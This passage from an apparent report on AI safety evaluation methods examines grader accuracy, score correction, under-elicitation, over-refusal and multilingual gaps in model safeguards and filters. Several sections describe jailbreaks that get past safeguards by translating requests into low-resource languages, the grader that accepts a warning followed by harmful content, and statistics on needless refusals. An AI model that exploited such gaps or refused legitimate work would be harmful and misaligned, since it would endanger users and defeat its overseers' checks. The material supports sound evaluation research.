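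If scores on a safety benchmark correlate strongly with general capability, a rise in the score is poor evidence that a developer's safety work succeeded, because a larger model might have scored higher without that work. The benchmark may still measure safety, since a more capable model may be better at recognising a dangerous request. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

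Those models are now old, but Desai and colleagues found some of the same pattern in newer ones. Their results held for models released before and after October 2024. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of the same property. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models looked less safe. The unsafe-behaviour group includes WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a model that knows more science will look more dangerous on it.

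Tests of refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) gave distinct results, as their designers intended. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, and allowing for separate abilities produced a larger gain for these pairs of benchmarks (0.062) than for any other pairing. Because the inverse relationship is strong, the tests could be measuring either two skills or one general level of caution.

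### How well AI graders agree with people

The format results are a reason to examine AI graders directly. Studies comparing these graders with human judges have reached very different results, largely because they used different material.

Some studies have found that AI graders agree well with human ones. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which covers models that process sound and images, the majority verdict of five AI graders matched that of three trained people on 92.2% of 500 responses. *VERA-MH* (2026) tests simulated conversations about mental health. Clinicians who rated the same conversations agreed with each other at 0.77 after correction for chance, and AI graders agreed with the clinicians at least as well. The test's creators think it helped that they had narrowed the grading questions and arranged them in a fixed sequence.

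Raw agreement can also hide a poor grader. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an AI grader with two experts on 100 counselling dialogues. They agreed on 78% to 87% of the verdicts, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.33 to 0.39. When most items belong in one category, a grader can agree with people most of the time by always choosing it.

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports 5,000 decisions by an AI grader on whether responses were harmful. Human labellers considered the response harmful in 146 of these cases. The grader caught 70 of them and missed 76, a sensitivity of 48%. It also wrongly flagged 233 harmless responses, so only 23% of its flags were correct. About 94% of its verdicts were correct overall, but a grader that called every response harmless would have been right 97% of the time.

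Attempts to get past a model's safeguards produce stranger answers, which graders judge less accurately. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four specialised safety graders with 6,642 human labels and finds accuracy only slightly better than chance. Changing the graders' cutoffs did not fix this. Adding more graders is also unreliable, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

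Those figures come from hard cases. The researchers had people label only responses that another AI grader had already flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that any grader gets right. The people labeling judged 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless (the paper swaps the two percentages), so 78% of that grader's flags were wrong. We can't calculate from these labels how many harmful responses that grader missed.

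*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), a preprint by a single researcher, is mainly about compliant answers that graders miss. Eight AI graders scored the same 900 answers to harmful requests, and the share they counted as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, the small model Llama-3.1-8B labeled no answers compliant, while the reference grader labeled 128 compliant. The two still agreed on 78% of the answers, because the reference grader labeled 72% as refusals.

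The small graders mostly labelled compliant answers as evasive, seemingly because they reacted to an answer's framing instead of its content. A developer using such a grader would conclude that its safeguards had held. As a free check, Bin Safi proposes publishing how often each grader used each label. Readers who saw a zero beside hundreds of "evasive" labels would know to inspect those answers by hand.

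AI graders' performance also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds them better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted errors into medical answers and asked three graders to score the original and altered versions. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5, the graders' intervals ran from 0.51 to 0.68 for dosage errors and from 0.66 to 0.83 for errors in the choice of treatment. If graders also overlook wrong quantities in laboratory instructions, a biology test could credit a model with instructions that would fail.

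Human grades also need evidence that they are reliable. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of human annotators agreed on 85% and 79% of the answers they both rated, and the answers that the reference grader called evasive remained contentious. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires developers to state human graders' specific qualifications and any institutional affiliation. Developers should report the same agreement figures for their experts as for their AI graders.

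Evaluators should avoid relying on a grader from the model family under test. *Skewed Score* (2025) cites evidence that AI graders tend to favour answers from the same model, and offers a statistical method for estimating such biases and their uncertainty.

### Correcting a score for grader errors

If a developer knows how often its grader errs, it can correct the score. The rate that a grader reports includes the harmful responses it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

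observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 5% of a model's responses as harmful. The true rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.78, which is about 3.8%. At that rate, 38 or 39 of every 1,000 responses are harmful. The grader catches about 31 of them and wrongly flags about 19 of the rest, for a total of 50, which matches the 5% observed.

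When harm is rare, the answer depends heavily on specificity, because harmless responses are so numerous. With the observed rate and sensitivity unchanged, the corrected rate would be:

| Specificity | Corrected rate of harmful responses |
|---|---|
| 99% | 5.1% |
| 98% | 3.8% |
| 97% | 2.6% |
| 96% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 0% |

A developer therefore needs a precise estimate of specificity, which requires people to check many harmless responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in this estimate. Suppose the 5% comes from 1,000 responses, and people measured the grader's errors on 200 harmless and 100 harmful ones. The usual 95% interval, which treats the grader as perfect, runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. Their interval runs from about 0.2% to 6.7%. Checking 750 harmless responses instead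 of 200 would narrow it to between 1.7% and 6.2%.

The correction works only if the grader makes errors at the same rate on the new responses as on those that people checked. Lee and colleagues show that the share of harmful responses may differ between the two sets, but they assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reason to doubt that assumption, since graders' accuracy varied with the model and the kind of attack. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that small changes, such as to the style of the answers, could raise the share of harmful responses a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. If sensitivity in the example fell from 80% to 56% without the developer noticing, the formula would give 2.7% instead of 3.8%.

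A study of medical advice shows that a grader's error rates can differ from one set of answers to another. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used an AI grader to flag overconfident answers to questions with missing information. Three clinicians reviewed a sample, and the grader's specificity was 55% when judged against their majority view, meaning it wrongly flagged 45% of the answers they considered safe. At that specificity, the grader should flag at least 45% of any set of answers, even if all of them are safe. Yet it flagged only 24.7% of the answers in one part of the main study, and correcting that figure for a specificity of 55% would give a negative rate of unsafe answers. The grader's specificity there must have been higher than in the clinicians' sample.

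The same study reports a sensitivity of 100%, but this is based on only six unsafe answers, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 61%. Afrasyab concludes that such grades can indicate the direction of a change but not the absolute rate of unsafe answers.

A developer should therefore have people check responses from the model it plans to release, and report separate error rates for each important kind of request and each language. If the formula gives an impossible negative result, the developer has to investigate the grader rather than round the result up to zero.

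A developer can sometimes estimate a rate, such as the share of responses that are harmful, more precisely without an AI grader. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels to correct an AI grader's estimate with using them to estimate the rate directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, correcting the grader's estimate was not more precise for any of the seven graders they tried, although it was for one grader on an easier benchmark. By their formula, if 4% of responses are harmful, a grader would need about 97% accuracy on both harmful and harmless responses before correcting its estimate became more precise than having people grade a random sample.

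### When a low score reflects a weak effort

Grader errors affect every kind of evaluation. A claim that a model cannot do something may also be wrong because the testers did not bring out what it can do. In Desai and colleagues' data, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer.

The model could therefore have scored at most 33.4%, even if it had answered all the other questions correctly. If it had answered 80% of them correctly, it would have scored about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A reader could interpret such a low score as ignorance of hazardous science, although Desai and colleagues made no such claim.

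Very small changes to a prompt can have a large effect. In one trial, the scoring program could read hardly any of Phi-3.5 Mini's answers on a test of toxic comments. A one-line instruction to answer only "True" or "False" made nearly all of them readable without adding to the model's knowledge. Desai and colleagues also capped multiple-choice answers at five tokens (short pieces of text), which is enough to name an option but not to work through a problem in the answer. The cap is reasonable for comparing 53 models under equal conditions, but it would be a poor way to find the most that one model can do.

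Tools and repeated attempts can matter even more, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo in Barnett and Thiergart's security example. But more attempts do not help every attacker equally. A hacker can often see at once which attempt worked and ignore the rest, while someone following laboratory instructions may lose weeks on each failure. Cybersecurity tests should therefore report success over many attempts, and biology tests should also estimate how much time an attacker would lose on each failure.

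More attempts also give the grader more chances to err. A grader with 98% specificity would wrongly flag at least one of 100 independent harmless answers 87% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes an attack that tried up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, it appeared to be the most successful attack but ranked last once the researchers accounted for wrongly flagged answers. Evaluators should have a person confirm the successes before concluding that extra computation made a model dangerous.

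A developer who concludes that a model cannot do a task should report the model's scores at several levels of effort. Suppose a model scores 20%, 31%, 38% and 40% as a team doubles its working time from one day to eight. The gains are shrinking, which is some evidence that this team's methods are close to their limit. If the scores were 20%, 31%, 42% and 53%, they would still have been rising when the test ended, and the last score would be little evidence of the highest score the model could reach.

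Even a flat line applies only to the methods the team tried. Desai and colleagues, for example, did not train any of the models further, so their scores can't show what someone could achieve by doing so. This limitation matters most if outsiders can download or steal the model.

### Wording, repeated runs and leaked questions

A score should stay about the same when evaluators change something irrelevant to the claim. Afrasyab changed the instructions that four models received before answering medical questions. Under a standard instruction, the AI grader flagged 49.3% of 1,200 answers as unsafe and overconfident. Under an instruction to list missing evidence and avoid definite advice without enough information, it flagged 24.7%. With a second grader, from a different company, the improvement was 13 points instead of 25.

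The instruction that brought this improvement also reduced correct diagnoses on cases with complete information, from 80.3% to 50.3%. In a smaller experiment, Afrasyab kept the instruction's headings but told the models to commit to a definite answer, and the unsafe rate rose to 79.8%. The instruction is part of the system under test, so a developer has to test the system with the instruction its users will get and repeat the test if that instruction changes.

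Formatting can also change how models rank. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier study that showed models a few worked examples before each question. The average correlation was 0.25 on four benchmarks that required an exact match, compared with 0.74 on ten others. Those averages are rough, since the two studies had only three models in common, and a correlation between untied rankings of three models can take only four values.

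Grading rules also affect results. Bin Safi measured how three grading decisions, made after the initial grading, affected the share of answers that counted as something other than a refusal. One decision concerned replies that gave the protective opposite of a harmful request, such as explaining how to keep card details safe when the user had asked how to steal them. Together the decisions raised the share from 42.3% to 58.7%, although the answers were the same. The share of fully compliant answers barely changed. Evaluators should set such rules before they see the results, and say which of the two rates they are reporting.

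Random variation is easier to deal with, because evaluators can repeat the run. But a stable result can still be wrong. When Bin Safi sampled the small graders' verdicts three times, the graders missed most of the compliant answers every time, even though each grader's count of compliant answers changed by at most three out of 900.

A model that has memorised leaked test questions will give consistent answers to them, but those answers won't reliably show how it handles new ones. If it can answer 40% of such questions without memorisation but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score about 52%. Overstating a model's ability errs on the side of caution when a high score triggers safeguards, but memorisation is dangerous in a refusal test because a model that has learned to refuse the published requests may still comply with new ones.

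Evaluators can check for leaked questions by writing new ones of the same kind and difficulty and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. The comparison needs a lot of questions. With 200 in each set and scores near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points takes 800 in each set.

A gap in refusal rates between two sets of requests is hard to interpret. In Bin Safi's data, 58.1% of answers to requests from one public collection weren't refusals, compared with 42.8% for another. Earlier exposure to the second collection could explain the gap, but so could more alarming requests in it. When Bin Safi matched the requests by subject, the gap shrank from 15.3 to 11.4 points, with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

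### Using error bars in a release decision

The margin of error that developers usually report accounts only for the choice of questions and assumes that the answers are independent. Bin Safi's 900 answers came from 100 harmful requests, each presented in nine ways, and a model that refuses a request in one form is more likely to refuse it in another. If the correlation between answers to the same request were 0.3, the 900 answers would carry about as much information as 265 independent ones, and the margin around a 5% rate would grow from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. Evaluators should calculate the margin from the number of separate requests and the correlation between answers to the same request.

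Different decisions also need different summaries of the same results. In the imaginary biology gate with 200 questions and a cutoff of 60%, a model might score 38%, 42%, 45%, 49% and 56% on five wordings. The average is 46%, well below the cutoff. But an attacker can use the best wording, so the claim that the model lacks the capability depends on the 56%. With a margin of error of seven points, the model's true score on that wording might be above the cutoff.

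When evaluators try several wordings of a prompt, the highest score is partly luck, so they should test that wording again on new questions before they decide. They shouldn't average its score with the weaker ones unless the claim concerns ordinary users, who will phrase their requests in all these ways.

The developer should compare its limit on harmful answers with the upper end of an interval that includes grader error. With a limit of 6.5%, the model in the earlier example would pass on the usual interval, which ends at 6.4%, but fail on Lee and colleagues' interval, which ends at 6.7%. The developer could then pay for more human checks, reduce the model's failures or keep a restriction in place. It should choose the limit and the method for calculating the interval before testing.

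### What a sound test leaves open

Studies like these are good at exposing faults in a test before an accident occurs. If a grader never recognises compliance, or a test scores refusals as ignorance, the result can't support a release, and the developer has to repair the test or narrow what it claims the test shows.

A test that passes all these checks may still fail to predict harm. Two refusal tests could rank models identically, with grades that experts confirm and scores that don't change from run to run, yet consist of blunt requests that no serious attacker would make. Their agreement would show that they measure the same thing, but not that a model with a 2% failure rate leads to fewer injuries than one with 4%. Most of this research also concerns public benchmarks, and Desai and colleagues included only single questions with single answers. A private test in which a model works on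 a computer for hours may have different faults.

Statistical checks use only test results, so they can't show whether a score predicts what happens outside the test. To find out, someone has to compare scores with what people manage to do with a model's help, or with what the model does once it is in use.

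## Results by language, dialect and group of people

Developers usually report a safety score as one number for all users. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in English and 90% in Swahili, and nine in ten test prompts are in English and the rest in Swahili. Its overall score is 97.2%, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell that the model refuses fewer harmful requests in Swahili.

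Separate scores would show the gap but not its cause. The model may be less safe for Swahili speakers, or the grader may make more mistakes in Swahili. The people who labelled the answers may also disagree about what is harmful. Each cause needs a different fix, so a developer has to find out which one is responsible before retraining the model or replacing the grader.

### Models that are safer in some languages than others

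*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, concludes that models are significantly more vulnerable in languages with little training data. It cites a 2023 experiment in which harmful prompts translated into such languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for languages with plenty of data. Newer tests have found smaller and less consistent differences.

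The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Government institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks. Human annotators judged whether each response was relevant and avoided enabling harm. On average, they found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language.

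Larger gaps appeared within single kinds of harm. On jailbreaks, the acceptable share fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below it for the other. These figures are only indicative, because the institutes ran the tests only once per language and had few annotators.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial models, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million responses. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. But 22 configurations failed most in English, including all 16 from xAI's Grok family, which complied with 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

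Five Grok and DeepSeek models account for 20 of the 22 configurations, so the 22 are not independent cases. The full pool had only 16 models, each run at up to four settings. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether models seemed safer in Bengali because they didn't understand the question, and found incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. On a second set of prompts, they found the same reversal in 22 of 53 configurations. A developer therefore can't assume that its model is safest in English.

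To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a model from educational testing:

probability of a safe response = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt has difficulty β in English, the language adds γ for every prompt, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

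Educational testers use values like τ to find unfair questions, such as a mathematics problem about baseball that is harder for equally able pupils who have never seen a game. In safety tests, a large τ is a reason to check the prompt before attributing the result to the model. Native speakers found that one translation had changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car", which is a harmless request. They rated 40 of 945 translated prompts as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations account for some extreme results but not for the general pattern.

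### Needless refusals and poorer help

A model can also fail a group of users by refusing their legitimate requests or by answering them badly. According to the literature review, one study of 12 Indian languages found that asking for answers in a structured format led to more refusals but did not prevent jailbreaks. A developer who counted only refusals would have mistaken this for an improvement.

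Even a justified refusal can be worse in one language than in another. In the joint exercise, models that refused requests in Farsi still gave reasons and legal alternatives, but annotators thought the English versions were better. Some answers were useless. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's parent, one model wrote an incoherent biography and then switched to English to discuss the actress Reese Witherspoon. This failure matters little in a privacy test because the answer revealed nothing true.

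If someone writes in Telugu about wanting to die, a grader that looks only for harmful instructions would pass an incoherent answer, a bare refusal or the number of an American helpline. The joint exercise did not cover suicide or self-harm, so its results can't show how often this happens. To find out, a developer would have to score whether the answer makes sense, takes the danger seriously and recommends help the person could use. The developer should also count needless refusals in every language.

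### Graders and filters that misread some languages

A measuring instrument can be less accurate for some people than for others. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices failed to detect dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

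An AI grader can also hide a higher rate of harmful responses in one language. Suppose it flags 5% of a model's responses as harmful in each of two languages, with 98% specificity in both. If it catches 80% of the harmful responses in the first language, the true rate there is about 3.8%, as in the earlier example. If it catches only 50% in the second, the true rate there is about 6.3%. The published scores are identical, although the model gives harmful responses about 1.6 times as often in the second language.

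Grader errors can also make two languages appear to differ when their rates of harmful responses are the same. If 4% of responses are harmful in both languages and the grader catches 80% of those, it will flag about 5.1% of all responses in a language where its specificity is 98%, and 10.9% in one where its specificity is 92%.

Graders' accuracy appears to vary by language. In the joint exercise, the AI grader disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, while four of the ten languages had rates of 5% or less. The most common disagreement occurred when the model began with a warning but then gave harmful information anyway, and the grader accepted the warning. Developers can't use these rates in the correction formula because the rates combine missed harm with false alarms.

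Zhang and colleagues' grader agreed more closely with human reviewers, scoring 0.80 to 0.83 after correction for chance. But their check covered only 30 responses per language, and the reviewers relied on Google Translate for languages other than English, Chinese, Thai and Bengali. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, bilingual annotators checked 3,000 responses, and agreement, also corrected for chance, was 0.64.

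The results of Gaikwad's own experiment depend heavily on the grader. The small model Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 harmful prompts in English and 35 unsafe responses to 375 translated prompts in five other languages. A small AI model graded every response, and no native speaker checked its grades for Yoruba. If it wrongly flagged just over 9% of harmless responses in the other languages, that error alone would explain the gap. The experiment is a good reason to investigate, but a developer could not use it to estimate how unsafe the model is in Yoruba.

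Developers use similar models as filters, which block harmful messages to or from a chatbot. A filter's errors then affect users directly. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used hateful statements without slurs or insults, and harmless statements that resembled hate speech, such as a quotation from a racist followed by an objection. Two of the systems gave these results:

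| Filter and language | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard, English | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| PolyGuard, Hindi in Latin script | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both filters flag harmless statements least often in Hindi, but this is because they recognise less in Hindi overall, including harmful statements. Their low false alarm rate therefore doesn't show that they treat Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard flags harmless statements and misses harmful ones more often in Arabic than in English, so moving its cutoff would reduce one error only by increasing the other.

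These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless statements were chosen to be confusing and the filters were built to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues also work for or advise a company that sells harm detection, but their data and code are public, and other studies report similar problems. *AfriGuard* (2026) finds that specialised filters do worse than general-purpose models in African languages, both by blocking too much and by missing harm. *SingGuard* (2026), by the developers of another filter, reports that several competing filters have high precision (the share of flags that are correct) outside English because they flag very little. In *Bielik Guard* (2026), also by the developers of a rival filter, multilingual filters wrongly flagged 16% to 17% of Polish prompts, but the study could not measure how much harm they missed.

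Graders and filters can misread dialects of English too. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive. Annotators applied the label less often when told the tweet's likely dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers while developers train a model, are on average 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect. The bias can therefore affect the model's training as well as its test.

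Evaluators testing a model on a dialect need prompts from people who speak it. Many developers would instead convert standard English prompts automatically, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that such synthetic text underestimates the effects of real dialect.

### When people disagree about harm

Evaluators usually check an AI grader against human labels, but the people who supply those labels may disagree for good reasons. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied this in *DICES Dataset* by having many more people rate each conversation than the three to five that most projects use. In the more detailed half of the dataset, 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic groups each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers.

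Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" judgement of the conversation. After Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 careless raters, about 60% of the remaining judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

The raters' majority verdict differed from a trained safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. An AI grader that agreed perfectly with one of these standards would be wrong about a third of the time by the other, so a release committee has to know which standard the developer used.

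Averaging the labels can also hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 100 raters label a joke, and 25 of them belong to the group it is about. If 20 of those 25 and 15 of the other 75 call it harmful, the total is 35%, and the majority label is "safe". Another joke might be called harmful by 35% of every group. Only the first joke's ratings suggest that one community might react badly to the model.

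The disagreement may never appear if there are few raters. Aroyo and colleagues kept 104 raters, 23 of whom were Black. A random panel of five from this pool would have no Black member about 28% of the time, and a panel of three about 47% of the time. Quality checks can also change who is represented. Theirs removed six of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. Those numbers are too small to show that the check was unfair, but evaluators should report removals by group.

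Researchers using DICES cannot always tell whether an annotator sincerely disagreed or misunderstood the question, and its demographic categories are broad. Members of the same group also disagree with each other, and a person's beliefs may affect their ratings more than their demographic category does. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to consider anti-Black language toxic and more likely to consider African American English toxic.

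Test creators sometimes remove disputed items before anyone uses the test. Sabadin and colleagues compared their filters with the native speakers who had labelled the statements. The English collection had kept only statements on which most annotators agreed with the official label, and individual annotators scored 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. In French they scored only 0.70, because they had called 55% of the officially harmless statements hateful. All three AI filters designed to guard chatbots did about as well as the French annotators or better, but this result reflects the disputed labels more than the quality of the filters.

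Whose opinion should count depends on the claim. Whether a laboratory procedure would work is a factual question for qualified biologists, and polling demographic groups would not help answer it. For harassment, the views of the people it targets are part of the evidence. The developer should publish the distribution of ratings by group and decide before testing how much disagreement will trigger further review of an item. Evaluators should also record how they chose their annotators, what languages the annotators know and whether they have conflicts of interest, according to a checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

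### How many prompts each group needs

A model that passes a large test may have passed only a very small one in a particular language. If it has no failures in n independent prompts, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for its true failure rate is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model gives no unsafe responses to 1,000 test prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of unsafe responses is about 0.3%. If only 40 of those prompts are in Swahili, the bound for Swahili is about 7.2%. To reach a 0.3% bound for Swahili, the developer would need 1,000 Swahili prompts with no unsafe responses.

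Combining categories makes the problem worse. Ten languages, four age groups and two sexes produce 80 combinations, so 1,000 prompts would leave 12 or 13 for each. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for each combination would be over 20%. A statistical model such as Zhang and colleagues' can produce better estimates by using data from other languages and prompts. But it assumes that groups resemble one another, so it can make an unusually badly served group look more normal than it is.

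Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. The gap between the best and worst language is never negative, and it grows with the number of languages even if the system treats them all alike. Sabadin and colleagues simulated languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. The average gap, in percentage points, was:

| Prompts per language | 5 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
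| 100 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Shuffling the results among the languages thousands of times shows how large a gap between them would appear by chance. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the gap in missed hate speech was 68.6 points, against 23.5 expected by chance, so it was almost certainly real. The gap in false alarms was 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected by chance, so ranking the languages by false alarms would have been meaningless.

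By one calculation, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 20% when the rate in the others is 10%. If that language's error rate is 15%, detecting it takes about 800 cases per language. Each language needs this many harmful prompts and this many harmless ones. These figures are for prompts that are not variations on a few templates.

### Choosing groups without collecting too much about them

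A developer that divides its results in enough ways can find a division that looks fair and publish only that one. It should therefore list the groups it will report on before testing, starting with the languages it officially supports and those its users write in. It should also include groups for which earlier versions did badly and groups especially exposed to the harm being tested, such as teenagers in a test about self-harm. Evaluators can still try other divisions afterwards, provided they label those results as exploratory and confirm any surprising gap with new prompts.

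Broad language labels can hide differences that affect results. A single result for "Hindi" would combine text in its own script with text in Latin letters, which many people use online and which the filters above could hardly process. In the joint exercise, the country mattered as well as the language. Canadian evaluators translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and in that setting some prompts no longer described any misuse.

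Reporting results by language requires no personal data, because the language is visible in the text itself. Guessing users' race, disability or sexuality from their messages would create a new privacy risk, and the guesses could be wrong. A company can instead recruit volunteers who agree to give this information, as Aroyo and colleagues did, and let them decline to answer any question. Small categories could still identify people. Dividing the 13 multiracial raters in DICES by three age groups and two genders leaves an average of about two people in each combination. The company could publish results for broader categories and let an outside evaluator examine the detailed ones in confidence.

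### Which breakdowns matter for which gate

In a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the attacker's race or gender is unlikely to change what the model can do. The attacker's skill matters much more, because a model that is useless to a specialist may be very useful to someone with a basic science degree. The language of the request also matters, but for a different reason than in a fairness test.

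An attacker can choose the language. If a safeguard fails on 0.5% of dangerous requests in English and 10% in Yoruba, an English speaker can translate the request into Yoruba and translate the answer back. The relevant failure rate worldwide is then 10%, even if hardly any of the model's users speak Yoruba. The attack works only if the answer is good enough to use, so evaluators should test the model's ability in that language as well as its refusals. Gaikwad discarded a set of copyright prompts because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones.

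People asking for help usually can't switch to the language a model handles best. A better answer in English doesn't help someone in a crisis who speaks only Yoruba. Release gates for harms to users, such as encouragement of self-harm or abuse by a chatbot, therefore need results for each group that will use the product. SCAI's *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, from a conference in Singapore, calls for breaking down both the harms and the benefits of AI by sub-population, which would also reveal groups that bear a model's risks but get little use from it.

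### Rules for a release decision

A standard could require a model to meet the same safety limit for every listed group. This worst-group rule protects groups whose poor results an average would hide, and it suits misuse tests because attackers look for the language in which safeguards are weakest. But a good model may fail by chance. Suppose the upper bound on the failure rate must be below 1% in each of ten languages, and a developer tests 299 prompts per language and allows no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass in all ten languages only about 5% of the time.

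A larger test would solve this. With 1,000 prompts per language, the developer could allow up to four failures in each language and still meet the 1% limit, and the same model would pass in all ten about 96% of the time. The test would need 10,000 prompts in total, and someone who knows the language may need to check each one. A developer could avoid this work by removing difficult languages from its list, so the rule has to cover every language in which the product will respond.

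Another rule would limit the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. It draws attention to unequal treatment even when every group meets the minimum. But a developer can satisfy it by making the product worse for the best-served group. If a model fails on 1% of harmful requests in English and 4% in Swahili, raising the English failure rate to 3% would reduce the gap from three percentage points to one without making the model safer in either language.

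A gap limit can also penalise improvement. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well filters distinguished hateful from harmless statements, regardless of the cutoff used. Moving from the small version of Qwen3Guard to the 8B version raised the average score in nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 and Hindi stayed at 0.54. No language scored lower, yet the gap between the best and worst grew from 0.20 to 0.29. That is a good reason to spend more on Arabic and Hindi, but not to keep the weaker filter.

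The mildest rule is to require disclosure and leave the release decision to the developer. Sabadin and colleagues recommend publishing each group's error rate and sample size, the gap between groups and how much of it chance would explain, and the worst-served group's rate with its uncertainty interval. Disclosure is practical when the samples are too small for a pass or fail decision, and it lets a hospital in Nairobi see whether anyone tested the product in Swahili. However, the people at risk may never read the report, and disclosure does not prevent a developer from releasing a model it knows is unsafe for them.

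For severe harms, the strongest case is for applying the worst-group rule and publishing the gap between groups as a warning. Failing the rule need not stop the whole release. If the harm affects users in one language, the developer can send their riskiest conversations to human reviewers who speak it, or delay release in that language until the model passes a new test. If the harm is misuse, a delay works only if the model refuses to respond in that language. An attacker could still use Yoruba if the developer only left it off a list of supported languages.

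## Comparisons of test results with behavior and outcomes in the world

Developers use test scores to predict what will happen once people have access to a model. The most direct way to check a prediction is to compare it with the outcome, as the Michigan researchers did when they found that Epic's sepsis model missed most cases. AI researchers have begun to compare test results with what beginners achieve in a laboratory with a model's help, and with how often a released model misbehaves in ordinary conversations.

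### Novices in a biology laboratory

In early 2025, models began to outperform biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

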